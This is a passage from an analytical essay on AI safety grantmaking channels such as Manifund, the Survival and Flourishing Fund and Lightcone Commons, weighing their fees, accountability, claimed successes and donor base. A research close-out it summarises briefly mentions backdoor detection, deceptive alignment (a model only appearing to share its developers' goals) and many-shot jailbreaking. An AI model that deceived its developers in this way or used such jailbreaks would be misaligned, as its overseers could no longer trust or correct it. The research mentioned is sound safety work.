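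His main explanation, that funding coordination doesn't seem to pay well, is plausible. Every funder in a round benefits when somebody organizes it, so each has a reason to let the others pay, which is donor chicken over running costs. But Open Philanthropy's refusal is weak evidence for it, because it was withdrawing from nearly everything Lightcone did, and someone was prepared to pay for SFF's version. In 2024 the company that operates SFF advertised for a software engineer to work on the S-process at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. That salary alone would be 1% to 1.5% of the roughly $24 million SFF recommended that year. It may be easier to get one funder to pay for their own grant process than to get several to pay for a shared one.

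### What the channels charge

| Channel | Charge | Cost on $10M of grants | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | None; about $500,000 a year needed | $500,000 | Staff and evaluators |
| Lightcone Commons | 3% to the platform, 2% to evaluators | $500,000 | Staff, payments, evaluators |
| Manifund | 5%, requested from donors | $500,000 | Staff and payments |
| Fiscal sponsor, full service | 10–15% | $1M–$1.5M | Running the project's administration |
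| Fiscal sponsor, light service | 4–9% | $400,000–$900,000 | Processing donations |

The sponsors' rates come from Northeastern University School of Law. Sponsors usually take their fee out of the project's revenue and don't choose projects. Lightcone Commons instead adds its 5% on top of the grant, so a $100,000 grant costs the funder $105,000 and the project still gets $100,000.

Lightcone Commons solves Lightspeed's problem by charging all funders in the round a 3% fee, even if they send the money themselves. At that rate the platform would need to move about $16.7 million a year to cover the $500,000 that Lightspeed lacked, and Habryka expected the first round alone to come close. The real income will be lower, because large funders pay reduced fees and waiving the fee on the LTFF's roughly $2 million gave up about $60,000. The platform's budget also now depends on keeping a few large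 funders, any of whom can leave between rounds.

Funders also spend their own time. Habryka suggests two to three hours for those who already have an evaluator they trust, 10 for those who have to choose one from among strangers, and 50 for those who want to pick projects directly.

Manifund's *Ways to give* says that it may use up to 5% of general regranting donations for its operations. On the $2.0 million granted in the 2025 cycle, 5% is $100,000. Running costs look low partly because the regrantors are unpaid. If the 14 who made grants each spent the five hours a month that Manifund hopes for, they put in about 1,050 hours over the 15-month cycle. Valuing that time at $100 an hour would add $105,000, roughly doubling the cost.

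One commenter on Manifund's launch post thought regrantors should be paid as the sums grew, because the work is tough. Chen wasn't sure whether to pay by the grant, by the hour or by commission. Lightcone Commons chose commission. If seven evaluators had split 2% of a $20 million round evenly, each would have earned about $57,000, nearly three times the $20,000 Lightspeed paid. Habryka estimates that the work takes 40 to 50 hours or more. Discounts would reduce the commission, and the higher pay may attract people who are too busy to do the work for $20,000.

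An evaluator earns the same commission for distributing $3 million to three projects as to 300, though 300 take far more work. Habryka writes that many of the most effective grants are small, but the commission gives his evaluators no incentive to look for them.

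## Accountability: public reasons, follow-up and claimed successes

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons earn the same commission whether their grants succeed or fail, so their pay doesn't hold them accountable. For grantmaking to be accountable, the grantmaker should give reasons for each grant, someone should report what came of it, and the results should affect how much money the grantmaker directs afterwards.

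The four channels below all publish lists of what they funded, but differ a lot in everything else.

| | Manifund | SFF | Lightcone Commons | LTFF, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the grant | A named regrantor | A group of evaluators, some anonymous | Evaluators, who may use pseudonyms | Fund managers |
| Public reasons | The regrantor's comment, for most large grants | None from SFF, though evaluators may publish their own notes | None required | A report, unless the grantee objects |
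| Public results | A final report, if the grantee posts one | None on its grant lists | None required | – |
| Effect of past grants on the chooser | More money for good grants | New evaluators each round | Funders can switch evaluators | – |

### Giving reasons

For the eight largest projects of the 2025 cycle, Manifund's dashboard lists 25 contributions and shows a written reason for 19 of them, which make up about 94% of the money. Ryan Kidd and Lauren Mangla made five of the six contributions without a written reason, including $30,000 from Mangla for the research on acausal interactions. This is a good record for unpaid people, but the comments explain grants that the regrantors had already decided to make, so nearly all are favorable. Regrantors don't have to explain why they turned a project down.

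The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes the amount of each grant, the charity that receives it and its purpose, which is almost always "general support". Since 2025 it has also shown how much each track contributed, which helps readers spot conflicts of interest. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was due to get $1,607,000. Its president, Nate Soares, was an evaluator on the main track, which contributed only $46,000 of that.

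An asterisk on SFF's list marks a grant that an evaluator publicly opposes. In 2025, the company Ovelle Bio had two asterisks beside its $667,000 grant, and Zig Zag Technology had one beside its $30,000 grant. The list doesn't give the evaluators' objections. SFF says its process favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so some dissent is normal.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for late 2023 has bigger gaps. It includes the Lightspeed grants, and in January 2026 the purpose of about 70% of those was still listed as "TBD", pending an announcement from Lightspeed. One of them was $404,200 for an AI safety litigation project, with no receiving charity named either.

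Evaluators may publish their own notes as long as they protect applicants' privacy and the identities of anonymous colleagues. Zvi Mowshowitz publishes his at length, but his list covers organizations he believes are doing good work, and he will remove any that ask, so his criticisms of the projects he rejected mostly stay private.

Written explanations are optional on Lightcone Commons, though evaluators who never give any will probably attract less money. Even pseudonymous evaluators keep the same name across rounds, so funders can follow their choices over time, but the public can't.

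There are good reasons to keep evaluations private. An evaluator who knows that applicants will read the comments may leave out the most useful criticism, and a published rejection could hurt a small group's chances elsewhere. SFF at least shows the reasoning to Tallinn, who provides the money. But a small donor who wants to copy SFF's choices can't tell whether an organization got little money because the evaluators thought it was weak or because they thought it was already well funded.

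The LTFF took money from many small donors and published more than SFF did. Its *April 2023* report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 16 months in which the fund paid 327 grants worth about $12.2 million. The fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50% excluding those it rejected at first glance. Of the 327 grantees, 52 asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, but the fund did disclose that these grants came to $1.41 million, about 12% of the money.

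A donor asked how often the managers used a rough calculation to estimate a grant's value, and was told in the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) version of the report that each manager decided for themselves. This would make it difficult to check later whether the fund's estimates were good.

### Reporting results

Manifund's dashboard records the date, amount and regrantor of every regrant but has no column for results. Grantees can post a final report on their project's page. Nobody seems to have published how many of the projects from 2023 and 2024 have one, although Manifund could presumably count them quickly.

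Timaeus, an AI safety research group that Manifund regrantors first funded in 2023, later asked for $670,000 for four projects and received $80,680. More than a year after the funded work stopped, the group posted its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), in which it apologized for the delay and went through each project.

- Work on evaluating models by understanding their internals led to a project that Timaeus never published. Some of the ideas went into a later paper that the UK's AI Security Institute funded.
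- Timaeus didn't build its planned detector for backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers). Someone else independently completed a similar project.
- Work on deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, became a position paper and contributed to a paper at a major machine learning conference in 2026.
- Timaeus didn't do the project on many-shot jailbreaking, which uses a very long prompt to get around a model's safety training.

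The report is candid, and it would be unfair to call the grant a failure when Timaeus received 12% of what it asked for. Results are also hard to trace to a single grant. The AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and SFF were also funding Timaeus's work, so a donor can't tell which paper the $80,680 paid for.

Most of the public evidence about the first grant also comes from Timaeus. Its 2023 proposal on Manifund was for six months of research on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The team expected to confirm within six months that the approach was viable, and predicted concrete new alignment techniques within two years.

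Reporting on the first four months, Timaeus (2024) concluded that the approach was viable but no longer predicted that all structure forms in the distinct stages its theory describes. Its next funding request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, called the 2023 research successful. That may well be right, but Timaeus was applying for more money and so wasn't an independent judge. Other interpretability researchers could assess whether the two-year prediction came true.

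### What a bad grant costs the person who chose it

A Manifund regrantor whose grants go badly loses very little. Regrantors are unpaid, they keep their main jobs, and Manifund hasn't published a rule for taking a budget away. The main penalty is not getting more money to grant. In 2026 Manifund plans to top up the budgets of regrantors who are "making exciting grants", but it usually takes longer than a program year to find out whether a grant worked, so regrantors will mostly earn top-ups for choices that look good at the time.

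Manifund (2026) itself complains that making a great early donation does too little to increase a person's influence. Evan Hubinger, Marcus Abramovitch, Kidd and Rachel Weinberg all backed Timaeus as regrantors in 2023. In the 2025 cycle, Kidd and Abramovitch gave away about $310,000 between them, while Hubinger and Weinberg made no grants, perhaps because they didn't want to continue. Timaeus's biggest success came only at the end of that cycle, so the next program will be the first real chance to reward its backers.

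SFF brings in new evaluators each round, so few of them build a record that Tallinn could reward or punish. Lightcone Commons is better designed for accountability, because its evaluators can stay and funders can move money between them every three months. But three months is much too short to judge research. When the second round finishes in January 2027, the first round's grants will be only a few months old, so funders will still be choosing evaluators based on their arguments.

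### Manifund's list of successes

To persuade donors to fund its 2026 program, Manifund published a list of its best early grants. It had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rank all its regrants in hindsight, then listed those ranked first to fifth and eighth. Manifund doesn't explain why it left out the sixth and seventh.

| Project | Regrants | Other money around that time | What happened later, according to Manifund |
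|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 | $455,400 from SFF and Lightspeed | Merged into Resolution, which received $160 million |
| Rob Long | $7,200 | – | Founded Eleos AI |
| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $27,500 | $52,000 from Lightspeed, apparently for Bloom | Tools that interpretability researchers use widely |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | – | Standard test of hazardous knowledge in its subfield |
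| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | No earlier outside funding | Grew to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF | Grew to about 40 people |

The small grants are the most convincing of the claimed successes. ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, had a budget of $35,000 a year when Joel Becker and Hubinger funded it. The money let its founder, Jordan Schneider, do less paid consulting. ChinaTalk has since won funding from Coefficient Giving and others. Long called his grant "absolutely clutch" in his final report. Eleos later ran the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a frontier model, on Claude Opus 4.

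Neuronpedia's first funding was a $2,500 regrant for what was then a game. It later became an open platform for studying the internals of AI models, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic use it. The regrantors were more right about the person than about the plan. Bloom, who received the other $25,000, released a widely used software library and collaborated with Neuronpedia. He might have found money anyway, since Lightspeed's list includes $52,000 for "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study", which appears to be by the same researcher. However, Lightspeed recommended that grant only in its second tranche.

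The WMDP benchmark, a question set that Dan Hendrycks funded, is now the standard test for researchers who try to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Its adoption is more direct evidence of success than later fundraising. It is less clear that the project needed a regrant. SFF recommended $893,000 for Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety in late 2023, so he had other ways to support it.

Apollo is the weakest case, and Manifund admits that it is less exciting than some of the others because Apollo had already raised $2 million. Tallinn's grants to Apollo on SFF's late 2023 list total another $882,500. Manifund estimates that Apollo's company raised about $20 million in 2026, ten times its early funding, and so calls the regrant a tenfold return. But Apollo would have existed without Manifund, and the regrantors funded it early but after larger funders had already found it.

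The seven projects on the list received about $741,000, roughly a quarter of the $3.1 million that Manifund's regrantors gave to at least 113 projects before the 2025 cycle. Manifund hasn't published an assessment of how the other grants turned out. A ranking compiled in hindsight also favors projects that became well known, so it may miss a little-known project that prevented harm.

### How $143,000 became $7.6 million

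Manifund's boldest claim is that the Timaeus grant alone justifies the whole regranting program. In making it, Manifund treats Timaeus like a start-up and the donors like investors.

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including about $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors.
2. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution. According to Manifund, Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, its largest AI safety grant to date.
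3. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the AI Security Institute. Manifund allowed for the possibility that Geoffrey Irving, one of the founders, deserves much of the credit, and gave Timaeus 20% of it, or $32 million.
4. $32 million is 53 times $599,700.
5. The regrantors' $143,000, multiplied by 53, is $7.6 million. The whole program had cost $5.2 million.

The only number in this that Manifund chose freely is the 20%. The regrantors supplied 23.8% of the 2023 money, so

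value of the regrant = 0.238 × credit × $160 million ≈ $38.2 million × credit

| Credit to Timaeus | Value of the $143,000 | Covers the $5.2 million program? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $19.1 million | Yes |
| 20% | $7.6 million | Yes |
| 13.6% | $5.2 million | Just |
| 10% | $3.8 million | No |
| 5% | $1.9 million | No |

The claim therefore holds if Timaeus deserves at least about 14% of the credit for Resolution's grant. Someone who thinks Timaeus supplied half the team could reasonably assign it much more than 20%, so this assumption isn't the weakest part of the argument.

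Manifund compares Timaeus to a start-up without mentioning or accounting for dilution. When a start-up raises money, it usually issues new shares, which leaves earlier investors with a smaller part of the company. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of its imaginary equity each year, but doesn't reduce the 2023 donors' stake for the money it raised in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If each year's donors had received 20% of the shares, the 2023 stake would have shrunk by a fifth three times, to 51% of its original size.

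| Share issued to each year's donors | Return on 2023 money | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring dilution, as Manifund does | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| 10% | 39 times | $5.6 million |
| 20% | 27 times | $3.9 million |

Above about 12% a year, the grant no longer pays for the program, even with 20% of the credit. If the founders had sold part of their own holding each time, as they might with an impact certificate, nobody else's stake would have shrunk and the figure of 53 would stand. The $7.6 million depends on the terms assumed for these shares, which never existed.

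### Is a large grant the same as a large impact?

An investor in a successful start-up owns something that other people will pay for, whereas a grant is a budget for work still to be done. Coefficient Giving's $160 million covers the cost of Resolution's work, and any benefits will come later. Under Manifund's method, the Timaeus regrant will count as a 53-fold success even if Resolution wastes the money.

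The method also can't detect harm. Timaeus wrote in its proposal that developmental interpretability could inadvertently help make AI more capable. The team thought the risk was quite low for the next year but was less confident about the longer term, and it planned a fellowship to assess it. If the research did help make AI more capable, it might attract even more money.

Still, Coefficient presumably examined Timaeus closely, and had already given it $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. SFF also kept funding the group, using different evaluators, and recommended $276,000 in 2025, most of it as a matching pledge. This is good evidence that several well-informed grantmakers thought highly of Timaeus, but much weaker evidence of how much good the first $143,000 did.

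### Was the first money decisive?

Timaeus had already applied to Lightspeed and SFF when it posted its proposal on Manifund. Lightspeed later recommended $29,400 and SFF recommended $426,000, which Manifund describes together as a $455,000 SFF grant. Timaeus would probably have started without Manifund, but later. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, said the regrants let the team "start months earlier than we otherwise would have".

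SFF's list also includes $20,000 for the organizers of a summit on singular learning theory, the mathematics behind Timaeus's approach. The Timaeus team ran a summit on that subject in 2023, so some of them may also have received a little SFF money, although the list doesn't give a payment date.

The earlier start may have mattered a lot. When Timaeus (2023) announced its launch in October, it had just hired several research assistants, and SFF was still deciding whether to fund it. Groups that already have staff are easier to fund than those that only have a plan. Hubinger was also advising Timaeus by then, so at least one regrantor contributed more than money.

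But Manifund's arithmetic doesn't measure any of this, because it treats all the money from 2023 as one round and counts a dollar from August the same as one from November. By the same method, SFF's $426,000 would now be worth about $22.7 million. That is two and a half times the $9.16 million SFF's evaluators recommended in the whole round, so SFF's slow, six-person committee would pass Manifund's test too. The test supports giving early to good projects, but it can't show that regranting is better at this than the S-process.

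Manifund also argues for speed by citing *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. Manifund concludes that helping a safety project start three months earlier is very valuable. But a head start gained years before that moment matters then only if the research group is still further along because of it, which is plausible for a group that keeps growing but far from certain.

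### Do the failures matter?

Manifund responds to complaints that it leaves out its failures by arguing that giving is "hits-based". A few grants produce most of the value and nobody knows in advance which ones, so a funder that avoids failure will also avoid the best opportunities. Start-up investors routinely accept this. On this view, Manifund's regranting program would be a bargain even if most of its regrants achieved nothing.

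This reply is better than it may sound, because Manifund compares the value of one grant with the cost of the whole program, and that $5.2 million already includes the money spent on failures. Listing disappointing projects would not change the result unless some of them did harm.

Knowing about the failures would help show whether the regrantors were skillful or lucky. Suppose that 1% of promising young AI safety projects turn into something like Timaeus, whoever funds them. A funder who backed 113 of them at random would have a 68% chance of including at least one such success and a 32% chance of including none. One funder could therefore publish an impressive list while another couldn't, even if neither had any special judgment.

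The 1% is made up, but nobody has published the real figure, and without it one enormous success is weak evidence about how the next $5 million will do. It is also weak evidence about particular regrantors. Manifund suggests that donors look at who has made the best returns, but the whole program has had perhaps one or two big successes, so most regrantors' records are weak evidence of whether they choose grants well or badly.

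### How to test the claims

A fair evaluation would start with every grant from 2023 and 2024, since results are now available for many of them. Judges could sort the projects into rough groups, such as harmful, no visible result, useful and outstanding. Projects whose grantees never reported would go in their own group, which might be large.

It would also need something to compare the grants with. Lightspeed's grants from the same year are probably a better comparison than Manifund's unfunded proposals, because a panel chose them and many went to individual researchers in amounts similar to Manifund's. The unfunded proposals are still public, but comparing them with funded projects would mix up the effect of choosing well with the effect of having money. Projects that both channels funded would have to go in a separate group. Researchers would first have to find out what Lightspeed's money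 was for, because so many of its entries are still marked "TBD".

The judges should come from outside the platform and shouldn't know which channel funded a project, although they will know for famous ones. Outsiders may be hard to find in such a small field. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, for example, ran a grantee before becoming a regrantor. Several judges should look at each project, because even people who agree on the facts can value a project very differently, as the judges of Scott Alexander's certificates did.

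None of this would be expensive. Having three judges each spend an hour on each of 113 Manifund projects and 113 others would cost about $68,000 at $100 an hour, or 2% of the $3.1 million that regrantors gave in those years. A donor considering a gift of several million dollars could reasonably ask for this evaluation first. SFF already reserves the right to share applications with other funders who want to evaluate past work, so some of the material needed exists.

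For new grants, the easiest improvement would be for each regrantor to write down, when making the grant, what they expect to see in two years and what would change their mind. Timaeus did part of this in its own proposal. Manifund already publishes the regrantors' reasons, so it would only need to add one question to the form and send a reminder two years later.

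## Do these channels bring in new donors?

Even a platform that picks excellent projects may only be spending money that another AI safety funder would have spent. A channel could be worth more than that if its donors are new to AI safety, if its money is additional to what AI safety would have received anyway, or if the people choosing the projects are not the usual funders' staff.

A channel can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If Jaan Tallinn gives more in total because Lightcone Commons makes giving easier, the increase is additional money, although he is one of the field's longest-standing donors. If an Anthropic employee gives through Manifund instead of Coefficient Giving's AI safety fund, she may be a new donor, but her money would have reached AI safety anyway. When Dustin Moskovitz gives through Lightcone Commons, he isn't a new donor and the money may not be additional,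 but people outside Coefficient Giving may decide where it goes.

| Channel | New donors? | Additional money? | New decision-makers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regranting | Unclear, since the main donors are anonymous | Unclear | Yes, though two people directed 40% of the 2025 cycle |
| Self-funded regranting | Possibly some AI company staff | Unclear | Yes |
| SFF | No | Little sign of it | Yes, new evaluators each round |
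| Lightspeed Grants | Mostly no | Little sign of it | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | At most about a fifth of the first round's money | Depends on what Tallinn and Moskovitz would otherwise have given | Partly, since several evaluators came from SFF and the LTFF |
| Manifund's public pages | Some | Probably, in small amounts | Yes, every donor decides |
| Lightcone Infrastructure's appeals | Some, though many already used its services | Probably some | Yes, every donor decides |
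| Donor lotteries | Few | Probably little | Sometimes, depending on the draw |

Nearly every channel lets new people choose projects. There is much less evidence on whether the channels bring in new donors or additional money, partly because the platforms publish far more about who received money than about who supplied it.

### The donors behind Manifund's regrantors

In 2023, Manifund's regrantors had $1.5 million from the anonymous donor and what Manifund called "smaller grants from EA funders" (funders in the effective altruism movement). The EA funders already made this kind of grant, so their share, up to about $500,000, was probably redirected rather than new money.

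It is harder to tell whether the anonymous donor was new to the field. They nominated the regrantors with the biggest budgets, so they knew some of the field's people by name. But when a commenter suggested chat channels where donors could talk to their regrantors, Austin Chen guessed that this donor had neither the time nor the interest. That fits someone who wanted to support the field without working on it, the kind of donor regranting is meant to attract, but it also fits a longtime donor who was tired of reading proposals. Without regranting, such a person might have given the $1.5 million to the LTFF or kept it.

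It is even less clear who funded the later rounds. Manifund raised at least $2.25 million for 2025 without publicly naming the donors. It describes its donors of the past three years only as external and "less enmeshed in AI safety". Its dashboard shows every regrantor and every grant but not who funded the regrantors' budgets, so outsiders can't trace a grant back to the original donor.

AISTOF's grants, investments and loans through Manifund come from a fund that already existed to pay for AI safety, so Manifund makes them easier to carry out but doesn't add a donor. Manifund's 2024 community round brought in hundreds of new decision-makers but at most one new source of money, because a single anonymous donor supplied all $200,000.

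### Who pays for the shared rounds

The shared rounds have depended on Tallinn from the start. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, he was that program's primary funder. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, joined him in funding a Survival and Flourishing Fund round in 2023, and Moskovitz did so in 2026. Both were already funding AI safety, so neither was a new donor to the field.

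Lightcone Commons has attracted more funders. Habryka published tentative figures for its first round in July 2026, when funders could still join or leave.

| Funder | Planned amount | Share of the total | Already funding AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M | 41% | Yes |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M | 21% | Yes |
| Two anonymous donors | $3M or more, and $2M or more | 21% | Not public |
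| The LTFF and the ARM Fund | about $2M each | 16% | Yes |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $200,000 and $100,000 | 1% | Telleen-Lawton, at least indirectly |

The total is about $24.3 million, of which Tallinn and Moskovitz account for 62%. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund pools donations for AI safety much as the LTFF did, and Caleb Parikh heads both. Telleen-Lawton won the first donor lottery, and the group he funded with the money later ran AI safety programs.

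The two anonymous donors are therefore the only large funders on the list who could be new. Habryka wrote in *Lightcone Commons* that he knew little about how the smaller and anonymous donors give, but guessed that they would also focus on existential risk from AI. Even if he is right, the two anonymous donors may be giving to the field for the first time.

The list is also less diverse than it looks because Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. According to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Both men have other wealth, but if Anthropic's shares fell sharply, some of the field's oldest donors could have less to give at the same time as its most promising new ones, Anthropic's staff.

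Moskovitz's money shows how a channel can change who decides on grants even if it brings in no new money. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, once recommended $2.96 million over two years for Lightcone Infrastructure, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects and $370,000 as an "exit grant" for the rest of its work. Good Ventures, the foundation Moskovitz started with Tuna, later stopped funding Lightcone's area. Moskovitz is now putting about $5 million into a platform that Lightcone's chief executive runs, with $10 million planned over the first year if the first round goes well. If he follows evaluators like Eliezer Yudkowsky or Habryka, some of his money may reach groups that his own foundation had dropped. He could equally follow someone who agrees with Coefficient, or rank the projects himself, in which case little would change.

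### Does Tallinn's condition attract money?

Tallinn promised his $10 million on the condition that other funders put in $10 million too. The others on the July list planned to give about $14.3 million. But about $9 million of that was money already devoted to AI safety, from Moskovitz, the LTFF and the ARM Fund, so meeting the condition required only another $1 million from other funders.

The condition's effect depends on what Tallinn would have done with the $10 million if the other funders had fallen short. He might have given it through SFF, in which case they did not increase his total giving to AI safety. He might have kept it for a later year, in which case they only got him to give it sooner. Or he might have spent some of it on something else. Habryka says Tallinn's giving has also supported longevity research and legal rights for rivers, although most of it goes to work on superintelligent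 AI.

It also depends on whether the others gave more because of the offer. Moskovitz's $5 million is half a percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has allocated to catastrophic risks for 2026, so he could easily have taken it from money he already planned to give. The condition more likely influenced the two anonymous donors. Without their $5 million, the remaining donors would have been about $700,000 short, so a donor who knew the totals had good reason to think that joining would make a difference.

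A commenter on Habryka's post similarly thought that matching pledges often attract only money that donors would have given anyway. They thought it would be very strange to count a Coefficient grant as the match for money that Moskovitz gives through Lightcone Commons, or an SFF grant as the match for Tallinn's. The same person would then be paying both sides. Habryka replied that he didn't expect many applicants to ask for matches.

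Tallinn's condition is better than that kind of match because it required money from other people. It also made Lightcone Commons less likely to become a second SFF. If the platform had opened with only Tallinn's money, other funders would have had little reason to expect anyone to share their costs.

### How much the public gives

Public pages are open to anyone, so they ought to be the best place to find new donors. The dashboard shows how much the eight projects with the most regranting money in the 2025 cycle raised from regrantors and how much they raised from everyone else.

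| Project | From regrantors | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | $103,000 |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | $20,000 |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | $1,000 |
| The other five | $765,000 | $0 |
| Total | $1,112,000 | $124,000 |

Donors other than regrantors gave 10% of the money, and more than four-fifths of that went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which has thousands of readers and runs its own yearly appeal. They gave about 2% of the money the other seven projects raised. Forethought, Lyptus Research, the feature film, the research on acausal interactions and the *Asterisk* fellowship raised money on Manifund only from regrantors.

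These eight projects are a biased sample. They were listed because regrantors gave them a lot of money, so the regrantors' share is bound to be high. A project that only the public backed, such as the anti-mosquito drones of 2023, could not be on the list. Some projects may also have received all the money they asked for before the public had a chance to give. On the other hand, the $124,000 may include large gifts from people who already fund AI safety, so it may not all come from small donors.

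The best figure for the whole platform is that about 5% of its 2023 money came from about 40 newcomers, who gave an average of about $2,400 each. This leaves out members of the public who had used the site before, so the public's total share was probably somewhat higher.

Gifts from the public could have made up anything from almost none to about half of the roughly $5.9 million that Manifund gave out in 2025, and the public data don't allow a closer estimate. Manifund's regrantors made about $1.1 million of grants between April and December, and AISTOF's account shows $1.75 million. If the total includes both, about $3 million came from elsewhere. Some of that may be gifts from the public, but some could be regrants from early 2025, payouts for Scott Alexander's grants program or gifts from a few wealthy people.

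Regranting may sometimes attract donors indirectly. Neel Nanda's grants in the 2025 cycle included $50,000 for a project called "Philanthropic advising". If the project advises potential donors, as its title suggests, persuading one wealthy person to fund AI safety could bring in more than the public gave to all eight projects in the table.

### Minimum gifts

A donor who wants to do more than give on a public page usually needs to be rich. Lightcone Commons is open to people who give away at least $100,000 a year, and Manifund's self-funded regranting is open to people with at least $50,000 to give in 2026. Someone who gives away 10% of their income would have to earn $1 million a year to qualify for Lightcone Commons and $500,000 for self-funded regranting.

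The minimums make sense for the platforms. Lightcone Commons' 3% fee comes to $1,500 on a $50,000 gift and $150 on a $5,000 gift, and it has to pay for an onboarding call, the software, and the staff's work sending out any grants.

These barriers are still lower than those at Coefficient Giving, which explicitly seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to its funds, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The new platforms may be most useful to people who can give between $50,000 and $250,000, such as a senior engineer at an AI company. Manifund wants self-funders partly for their dealflow (the fundable projects they get to see), and says it is especially excited about people whose networks other funders don't cover well.

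Donors have fewer choices if they want to give more than the $2,400 that a typical new individual gave on Manifund in 2023 but less than the $50,000 minimum. They can give on public pages or to a pooled fund such as the Transformative AI Fund. Donor lotteries were designed for these donors, but nobody seems to be running one.

### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI staff

The strongest argument that these channels could bring in new donors is that thousands of people at AI companies are becoming rich, and many of them worry about AI. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. WFTV reported that the company was valued at a record $1.5 trillion on its debut, and that its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price.

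These are values on paper. In March, Transformer had estimated the same pledge at $37.8 billion. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the shares fell below the offering price within days of the listing, and that the founders can withdraw their pledges, which are voluntary. It cites an estimate of $156 billion for all the commitments by Anthropic and its staff, but stresses that this is a possible future value that has not been paid out.

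Ordinary employees matter more than founders to regranting platforms, because a founder with billions can hire a staff. In October, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reported that about half of the employees take part in a program in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity. That is roughly 2,650 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. If one in ten of those participants gave $100,000 a year through Lightcone Commons, they would add $26.5 million a year, more than the combined total from the funders listed for the first round.

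When Anthropic was rumored to be raising money at a $60 billion valuation, the forum post *akrolsmir's shortform* estimated how much its staff might donate. If 20% of employees donated 20% of their equity, the total would be $90 million a year, or $180 million if the company matched donations one to one and $360 million if it matched them three to one. The same formula at a $1 trillion valuation gives $1.5 billion a year before any match, which is 1.5 times Coefficient Giving's 2026 allocation for catastrophic risks. This is probably a poor forecast. More employees take part in the donation program than the estimate assumed, but the company has issued many more shares since then, and donors can choose any cause.

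Effective altruists at Anthropic may prefer to fund malaria nets or animal welfare over AI safety, and charities in both fields are preparing for the money. More than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, according to Dagens PS, but the pledge doesn't require them to support AI safety.

How much these employees have given to AI safety is much less clear. Many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so the public offering has had little time to affect their giving. They had some earlier chances to get cash, including in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. By March, employees had given $401,250 to four political candidates who support AI safety regulation, according to federal election records that Transformer compiled. This money supported a cause close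 to AI safety, but it went directly to campaigns, which Manifund's regrantors generally can't fund.

Leo Gao, who made ten grants totaling $100,000 through Manifund, seems to be the only documented example of an AI company employee giving on this scale through one of these channels. Other lab employees, including Nanda and Ethan Perez, have given away someone else's money as regrantors.

In November 2025, OpenAI let current and former employees donate vested shares, about 18 months later than expected. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reported that some early employees could give millions of dollars but had little time to decide. There seems to be no public total of their donations, or any record of how much went to AI safety.

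Manifund had tried to speed up this kind of giving. Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* (2025) describes an arrangement for employees who wanted to donate but couldn't sell their shares. An outside donor would provide cash that the employee could direct to a charity immediately, and would receive the proceeds when the employee's shares were eventually sold. This could have brought in money years earlier, perhaps from outsiders who mainly wanted a stake in Anthropic. By April 2025 the plan had stalled because Anthropic wasn't very interested and was arranging something else with donor-advised funds.

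When the employees do give, they may well use an adviser. Transformer expects Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project to benefit. Longview alone directed about $60 million in 2025, roughly two and a half times the amount planned for the first round of Lightcone Commons. If an Anthropic engineer gives to Coefficient's AI safety fund, the field gains a donor and more money, but the same staff decide how to spend it. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, raises a similar concern about groupthink.

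Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, argues that newly rich donors would probably do worse without a shared platform. They are busy, he writes, and by default many will pick safe and familiar charities, leave their decisions to bureaucratic organizations or people with other interests, or give nothing for years. He hopes a platform can prevent this. He will earn 2% of the money that funders send through him, so he isn't neutral, but others agree about the delay. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by WFTV, says that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their wealth. If the usual alternative is an untouched donor-advised fund, a platform could add a lot by getting donors to act sooner.

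### Grantees that refuse AI company money

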